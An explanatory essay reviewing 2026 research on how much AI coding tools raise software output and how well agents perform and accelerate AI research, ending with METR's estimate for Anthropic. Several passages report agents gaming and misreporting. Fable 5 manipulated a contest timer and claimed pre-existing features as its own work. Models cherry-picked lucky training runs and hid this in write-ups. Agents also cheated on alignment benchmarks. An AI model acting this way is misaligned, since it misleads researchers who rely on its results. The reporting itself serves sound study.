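A merged pull request is only an intermediate product. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed work through to finished tasks at 718 firms, up to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks, which firms close once the code is in use, rose slightly but not significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. A count of tasks would miss some of the gain if tasks had become bigger, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this when they predicted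 how long each task would take an engineer. They also found that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

A Stripe fellowship, a Harvard Kennedy School programme and Schmidt Sciences funded the study. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, provided the data and checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

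| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Some of this decline may mean little. Agents can write long-winded code, and a release can contain more new features than it used to. But Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate how easily extra code can substitute for that work and arrive at an elasticity of 0.25, which is low. As an illustration, let C be the amount of code and H the human effort, both starting at 1 and counting equally. With this elasticity, output is

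(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling C raises output by 21%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26% while H stays the same. Amdahl's law gives larger gains because it assumes people can spend the hours they save on the remaining steps.

The economists also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, though barely in one marketplace, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the additional apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use. Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator paid for part of the study, and the economists used internal Microsoft data to identify who had adopted which tool.

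MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that the researchers expect better AI to relieve some of these bottlenecks. Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software teams, linked AI adoption to slower delivery in 2024 but to faster delivery in 2025. Dubach, who compares the two reports, notes that both linked AI to less stable software.

### A company that set a target

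In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

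The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Part of the increase was common to all developers, including those who did not use AI. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month. They attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to adopting AI and continuing to use it. Two other methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

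An engineer could meet such a target by cutting every change in half. He and colleagues looked for this and found little sign of it:

- The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and very small ones became less common.
- New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole.
- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.
- Output hardly changed when the target was announced, but rose when each developer started using AI.

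The larger size of the pull requests makes it unlikely that developers simply split the same work into more of them, but it is not evidence that the added code was useful. The increase in size could also partly reflect wordier code.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, though it would miss damage that takes longer to appear. The company's chosen measure captured none of this, and it also left out cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold.

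The target may not be why reviews became less thorough. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) examined 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agents. Reviews became quicker and less detailed in both groups. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more.

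### Lines, percentages and tokens

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found that research on coding assistants has used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study uses five, while companies tend to publicise one or two, usually the ones their software already records.

Counting lines of code shows that people are using a tool and roughly how much text it produces. But the same program can take 50 lines or 500, and a good change often removes code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. A merged pull request is better evidence because a person or a program accepted the change, but it doesn't show whether the code later needed repairs, which seem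 to be somewhat more common for agents' code.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much more code developers produce or whether their programs are better. Google's figure of 75% for its new code shows that its engineers approve a great deal of generated code. Suppose a developer used to write 100 lines a day. If AI now writes 75 of those lines, its share is 75%. If the developer still writes all 100 and AI adds 300 more, its share is also 75%, but the amount of code has quadrupled. People can also distort such figures when they repeat them. Dubach traces an often-quoted claim that AI writes 41% of all code to a figure for users of GitHub Copilot, which someone had extended to every programmer.

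Some companies require employees to use AI. Shopify calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of all employees, and Coinbase fired engineers who did not adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. At Meta, a dashboard ranked employees by how many tokens they used, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a Fortune report that the top user used 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

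Token counts are useful for controlling a budget, and a count near zero shows that an employee is not using the tools. But they are very easy to game as a target, because anyone can leave an agent running on a pointless task. At the company with the doubling target, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may use more AI because they have more work to give it. To the extent that this explains the pattern, a manager who ordered everyone else to use more tokens would be falling into causal Goodhart, and would increase the company's bill without getting more software.

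## Which parts of AI research coding agents can do

AI companies also use coding agents for their own research, such as developing training methods, since much of it consists of writing and running software. Reinforcement learning on test results normally uses only the score, even though a failed program often produces an error message that shows what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO, a method that uses the model as its own teacher to turn these messages into detailed guidance.

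A project like this has roughly six steps, and some are much cheaper to check than others.

| Step | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Can a model learn more from error messages than from scores alone? | Ask experts, or wait to see whether the answer proves useful |
| Design an experiment | Pick the models, the tasks and the rival methods | Ask experts, though some flaws appear only in the results |
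| Write the code | Add the method to a training program | Run it, which exposes crashes but not every bug |
| Run the experiment | Keep training jobs going on rented GPUs | Read the logs |
| Read the result | Decide whether the gain exceeds chance variation | Repeat the training, at full cost each time |
| Decide what next | Improve the method, test it elsewhere or drop it | Try the alternatives, which researchers can rarely afford |

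Choosing questions and experiments, and interpreting the results, takes research judgement, which researchers often call taste. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic taste ("picking what mountain to climb") and tactical taste ("choosing how to climb the mountain"), and argues that better taste lets researchers achieve more with the same computing power. If one in 50 of a laboratory's ideas works and each takes a day to test, the laboratory finds a good idea every 50 days on average. A researcher who could discard half of the bad ideas before testing would reduce that to about 25 days.

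### Writing and running the experiments

Some of the evidence that agents can do the engineering comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study by the CRUX project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it had received before. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented GPUs and web access to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

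The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers had to repair one bug in the scaffold, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

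In a more ambitious case, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, which saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the work done after a model's initial training on text, including reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol worked from a fairly vague prompt and an existing script. People had already chosen the goal and provided part of the method. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on GPT-5.6 does not mention the episode, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

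Running without errors is also a weak test of research code. A program can train a model for days and still implement the intended method incorrectly, which can make a good idea look bad.

### Contests with a fixed score

In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models competed to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Each agent received eight GPUs and a training program that took 3,290 steps to reach a set level of performance. The best human entry took 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but had no internet access to look it up.

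Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and the older GPT-5.5 8%. These are each model's best results, as Prime Intellect tried most models several times and continued the promising runs for longer. Fable's best run took almost nine days and Opus 5's about three. After 24 hours, Fable had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%.

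None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Most found similar ideas, all close to published ones, and differed mainly in how they tested them. Results vary with the random numbers used in training, so a small improvement can look like a failure in a single run. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried old ideas after changing the rest of the program. Late in its run, Fable tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together. These choices show tactical judgement, but in a setting where every experiment produces a numerical result.

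Prime Intellect had also made the number hard to inflate. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times from fixed random seeds and beat the target on average by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries. These rules existed because agents in earlier contests had abused the statistical test. This time, an AI monitor checked every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds of reports.

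Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research, ran a contest with more loopholes, described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. The agents had to train a network to classify small pictures from CIFAR-10 with 94% accuracy, as quickly as possible on one GPU. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat 1.98 seconds.

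Fable's program began training on images reduced to 24 by 24 pixels, moved to 28 by 28 and finished at the full 32 by 32. Programmers had long used this technique for larger images, but it did not appear in the public entries for this contest. Opus 4.8 also came up with the technique but never tried it. It had wrongly assumed that existing programs already used it.

During the contest, however, Fable's measured improvement had been about 22%. Fulcrum got the 7.6% figure by removing the changes that exploited the rules and timing the best program 200 times. Fable had moved some preparation outside the timed part of the program. It also had the program wait 60 seconds before the timer started, so that the GPU could cool down and run faster, and it resubmitted equivalent code in the hope of getting a faster machine. In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the training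 itself. It often turned to the tricks after declaring the work finished, when an automatic message told it to keep improving its score.

The final reports were also unreliable. In one run, Fable found no real speedup but listed as its own achievements several features that were already in the program it was given. Anyone relying on that report would have misjudged both the program's speed and the reasons for it.

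Newer models have continued to improve on scored research tasks. Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a task in which an agent has 24 hours and one GPU to compress a fixed body of data. A program checks that the compressed file restores the original exactly, and the score counts everything needed to decompress it. Claude Fable 5.1 compressed the data to 1.3560 bits per original byte. Fable 5.2 reached 1.2505, close to the 1.2435 of an established compression program, at a cost of $443.

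### Alignment failures that benchmarks can detect

Alignment research aims to make models behave as their developers and users intend, and some of its problems also have scores. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, trained the models and used the benchmark results to revise their methods.

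The agents found improvements for all ten failures while largely preserving the models' other abilities. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Tricks that only raised the visible scores would probably not have carried over so well. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

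Eight hours is little time for a person to develop a training method, and the agents' result came from repeated testing. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can beat a researcher's first day of work on a problem like this, but weaker evidence about what 28 researchers could do in a month. An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), also found that agents could outperform people on a problem with a clear score. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

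*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes problems with such work in three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact, where a single run could produce a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. Some agents cheated openly to raise a score, while others improved the score without addressing the question it was meant to represent.

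The most important judgements in alignment may have no benchmark. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a research programme that ends in an estimate of how likely the next generation of AI is to be safe. Agents could contribute many pieces of research with errors that people miss, and the estimate that combines them could be badly wrong even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. Developers cannot safely test such an estimate by waiting to see whether it was right, so success at reducing measured sycophancy does little to answer this argument.

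### Open questions and a new training method

The CRUX agents did much worse at science than at engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas. But the agents tested them on small datasets that they had invented or picked by hand, then treated a failed test as proof that the idea was wrong. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could help, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

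Both agents had a separate reviewing agent, which rejected every draft it saw and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they seldom reconsidered the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and if anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

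Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But their criticisms were specific, and repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as SDPO without having seen it, a task between a contest and an open question. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. They had to come up with ideas, implement them and interpret the results without internet access.

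On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and the part that followed the rules achieved only 15% at equal training time. The idea also seems to have come from earlier methods. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. This is regressional Goodhart. If chance moves a score by a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and they barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. A researcher would have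 had to check all of the work before using it.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither fully matched the original result, even though both already had the idea. This tempers CRUX's encouraging results on engineering, because an agent can write code that runs without getting a method to work as well as its inventors did.

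### Does measurement explain the difference?

Agents did best in the studies that gave them a reliable score, and worst on the CRUX questions, which had none. This is to be expected, because an agent with a score can try hundreds of changes, keep those that help and recover from most of its mistakes, as Greenblatt argued about software that is easy to check. Without a score, the agent has to decide for itself whether an experiment failed because the idea was wrong or because the experiment was poor.

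But the Epoch test had a score too, and the agents still failed. Computing time alone doesn't obviously explain this. Fable's best run in the Prime Intellect contest used about 1,670 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for 8.7 days), compared with the 3,000 available in the Epoch test, though each experiment may have needed more computing time in the Epoch test. More likely, small changes and known techniques could produce most of the improvement in the Prime Intellect contest. To match SDPO in the Epoch test, an agent needed either a better idea than the published ones it knew or an unusually good implementation. An agent can see from its score that it hasn't found such an idea, but the score gives it little help in finding one.

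Some of the CRUX failures also weren't caused by missing measurements. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which a program could have checked. The agents could see their remaining budget and had instructions to use it. Even on research quality, they had useful criticism but didn't use it well.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide the missing score and allow reinforcement learning on research. Their experiment cannot show whether the reviewers are good enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A model trained on such reviewers' scores might also learn to write papers with whatever features raise those scores, much as models trained on scores for web pages learned to write longer code.

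The studies differ in their models, budgets and fields, so comparisons between them are rough. The CRUX agents mostly ran Opus 4.8, while the best contest results came from Fable 5. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR had found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A better test would give the same agents the same question, but provide a score to some and only written feedback to others. Until somebody runs that test, the most defensible view is that a good score helps agents a great deal, provided they can reach the goal through a series of small improvements.

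### Judging what is worth trying

Several groups have tried to measure research judgement separately. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they were highly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

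A model that guessed would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, its score would fall between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. A reader of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Expert preference is itself a proxy for the value of research, and experts disagree even on this selected set. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a different proxy. It gives agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, has them write proposals, and compares these with the papers researchers in each area published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding directions that a community later pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. This fits the CRUX result,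 in which agents started with sensible hypotheses and then designed weak experiments.

Published papers show what researchers chose to work on, which depends on fashion and funding as well as merit. An excellent proposal that nobody pursued would count as a miss. If developers trained models to score well on *IdeaTaste*, the models might learn to predict which topics will be fashionable next year, and research that followed their advice would become less varied.

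Agents do better at proposing small experiments. In *rTaste* (2026), a model reads a new paper, proposes five inexpensive follow-up tests, predicts their outcomes and chooses among them. On average, about three of the five proposals from the larger models met the benchmark's standard, compared with about one from the smaller models. Running a model as a team of agents did not measurably improve the proposals. The agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at making them. However, language models audited these results, so the findings depend partly on the kind of judgement that *TASTE* found weak.

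### How much originality progress needs

Weak judgement matters less if most AI progress comes from work that requires little judgement. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that AI research consists largely of building tools, optimising complex software and testing changes to training, and that much of this amounts to software engineering. *Automating AI Research* (2026), in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI has already automated "a major component of AI R&D" by taking over the coding. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its work with Claude.

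That last figure is hard to interpret because some decisions matter far more than others. If a project involves choosing one research question and 99 settings, an agent that chooses only the settings has made 99% of the decisions, but its work is wasted if the question is bad.

Ordinary engineering can still be valuable. GPT-5.6 Sol improved the GPU kernels that OpenAI uses to run its models, which cut serving costs by 20%, according to a Chinese press report (程, 2026, *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归*). *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that spent two days trying about 700 changes to a training program by Andrej Karpathy. The agent found about 20 improvements that Karpathy had not found himself, and together they made training about 11% faster.

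Small gains also add up. The same essay reports that a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, has cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 over 77 records. That is a 32-fold speedup, but the average record took only 4.4% off the previous time. The gains varied, though, and some records may have depended on an original idea.

The agent's 20 changes to Karpathy's program each saved a little over half a percent. About 600 changes of that size would match the 32-fold speedup, and the agent would need two months to make them at ten a day. It probably couldn't keep up that rate, because the easiest improvements usually come first. New methods such as SDPO create more opportunities for small improvements, though. If there are many of these, agents could contribute a great deal without original ideas, but if agents use them up faster than researchers can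 supply new methods, research judgement becomes the bottleneck.

Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much work at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score. The companies have the best evidence, since they can see which of their past gains came from new ideas and which from tuning.

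## How much AI is speeding up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an outside organization, access to many of its records for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. This figure describes how fast the models gain abilities. People easily confuse it with how fast researchers write code or how much research they complete, which can grow by very different factors.

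### Faster coding, more research, better models

Code is the easiest of these to count, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the company's eightfold rise in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

Kwa argues that the eightfold rise still implies at least a doubling of research output, provided each line is as useful and concise as before 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.83, times the output. But this formula assumes that extra code can make up for a lack of other work, which may be false. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of thought and discussion to be useful, researchers whose coding became instant could at most double their useful code,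 by spending all their time on the other half of the job, and the rest of an eightfold increase would be wasted. A comment on Kwa's note describes a milder problem, in which people test more ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power goes into its training and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Researchers call the product of the two effective compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods raise efficiency about sixfold a year. At twice that pace, efficiency would rise 36-fold in a year, because successive gains multiply.

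Faster coding speeds up research if writing code was what held researchers back. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait a week for GPUs, and a researcher with poor judgement will run more bad experiments. Even good research yields less over time if the easiest improvements come first.

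### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down its offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

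Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those that a program or a language model can grade, at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times the old rate, or by three times. It cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

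METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. For now, readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in its own words.

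Anthropic had given a lower figure in August, when its public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The evidence is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from two, but two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, so the choice between defensible ways of calculating the speed-up can affect whether the company has to act. The threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and automation plausibly explains the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already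 crossed the early warning threshold.

### The index behind the estimate

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original index to compare models that have taken different benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

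expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The number α sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. With α = 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, one 30 points above scores 95%, and one 40 points above scores 98%. Because some models share benchmarks, the index can also compare models that do not, so it can follow progress after an old benchmark becomes too easy.

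In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate varies because capability has no natural unit, so slightly stretching or compressing the upper end of the scale can make acceleration appear or disappear. AECI alone therefore cannot establish a doubling of the pace, and METR's case depends heavily on evidence the public has not seen.

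Faulty benchmarks could push the estimate either way. Suppose 16% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, about the share OpenAI found to be faulty in SWE-bench Verified. A model that goes from solving 90% of the sound tasks to 95% should gain about 7.5 points at α = 0.1. But its overall score rises only from 75.6% to 79.8%, which the formula converts to 2.4 points. Broken tasks can thus hide much of the best models' progress, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

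Memorised answers and shortcuts have the opposite effect, but they distort the growth rate only if their effect grows over time. If they gave every model five extra points, the growth rate would not change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader's reanalysis of METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15. To explain the whole acceleration, score inflation would have to grow by 14 points in a year. On a benchmark with α = 0.1, that would raise a true score of 50% to 80%, and similar inflation would have to occur across most of the index. A smaller distortion is more plausible. Inflation that raised a true score of 50% to 60% would add about four points, and without them progress would be 1.6 times the old rate instead of 1.9.

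METR also got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It says the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Epoch AI's own index covers public models from every developer. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend in November.

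The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models continue the steeper climb, which makes a single jump hard to defend. But a jump can occur together with a smaller change in slope. When dprkay allowed for both, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new trend started ten weeks later. The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope affects forecasts a good deal, because a company can repeat a jump only by finding another improvement of that kind.

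### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Because progress multiplies, one way to read this is to split a doubling into five equal factors of about 1.15 and credit four of them to AI, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

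Other readings of "80%" hardly change the result. If AI adds 0.8 to a normal rate of 1, the rate with AI alone is 1.8. If instead the rate would fall from 2 to 1.2 without AI, AI multiplies it by 1.67. The estimate of total acceleration matters much more. With the same 80%, AI's factor is 1.2 if the total is 1.3, and 2.4 if the total is 3. If AI caused only half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.4.

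Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for the 80%. METR did say it was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but other explanations besides AI are possible. Of eleven researchers quoted in the assessment, two mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor, according to dprkay. Another researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

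AECI began to climb faster in October 2025, but *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring of 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by a factor of only 1.4 at the start of that year and 1.6 a few months later. Engineers who work 1.4 times as fast cannot double a company's progress. METR accepts that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks AI became the main cause later. If the pace was constant throughout, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as the other contributions shrank, which would be quite a coincidence. dprkay suggests that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. METR's data are too noisy to rule this out.

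Comparing companies would be a better test of AI's share of the acceleration. If a developer with weaker internal models and less AI use had accelerated just as much over the same year, the 80% figure would be hard to defend.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's result to infer how much AI must have sped up researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

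If training compute contributes c to yearly progress and better methods contribute a, total progress is a + c. Doubling the total while c stays the same requires methods to contribute 2a + c, or 2 + c/a times as much as before. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to compute contributing between half as much as methods and the same amount. To allow for doubt about METR's figures, Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3.

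Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays fixed, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Faster discovery also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra arrives at a factor of about ten, and compares it to a bubble in which researchers experience "ten days for every day that passes in the outside world".

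Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if researchers worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Cotra's formula gives almost the same answer before accounting for diminishing returns. If c is half of a, a fourfold speed-up doubles the contribution of methods, and total growth is multiplied by 2.5/1.5, or 1.67.

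In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to ten, but the polls are weak support for that figure. Staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised a more formal Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Technical workers in METR's spring survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They did not have Anthropic's best internal models, but even their forecast for 2027 is far below 12.

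Cotra's conclusion depends most on the square root in the formula. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of discovery and computing power for one-third, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 5.2 times as much work instead of 9. The best check would be a controlled measurement of how much more productive the latest models make researchers. If they were only two or three times as productive while progress stayed at double the old rate, either the formula would be wrong or something other than AI would be causing much of the acceleration.

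Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added evidence on the ratio c/a in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders who relied on them overestimated how much of the progress came from computing power rather than better methods.

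This makes METR's finding about training compute more plausible and somewhat lowers Cotra's estimate. If compute contributed only a quarter as much as methods, methods would have to improve 2.25 times as fast to double progress, and researchers would have to work about five times as fast before diminishing returns.

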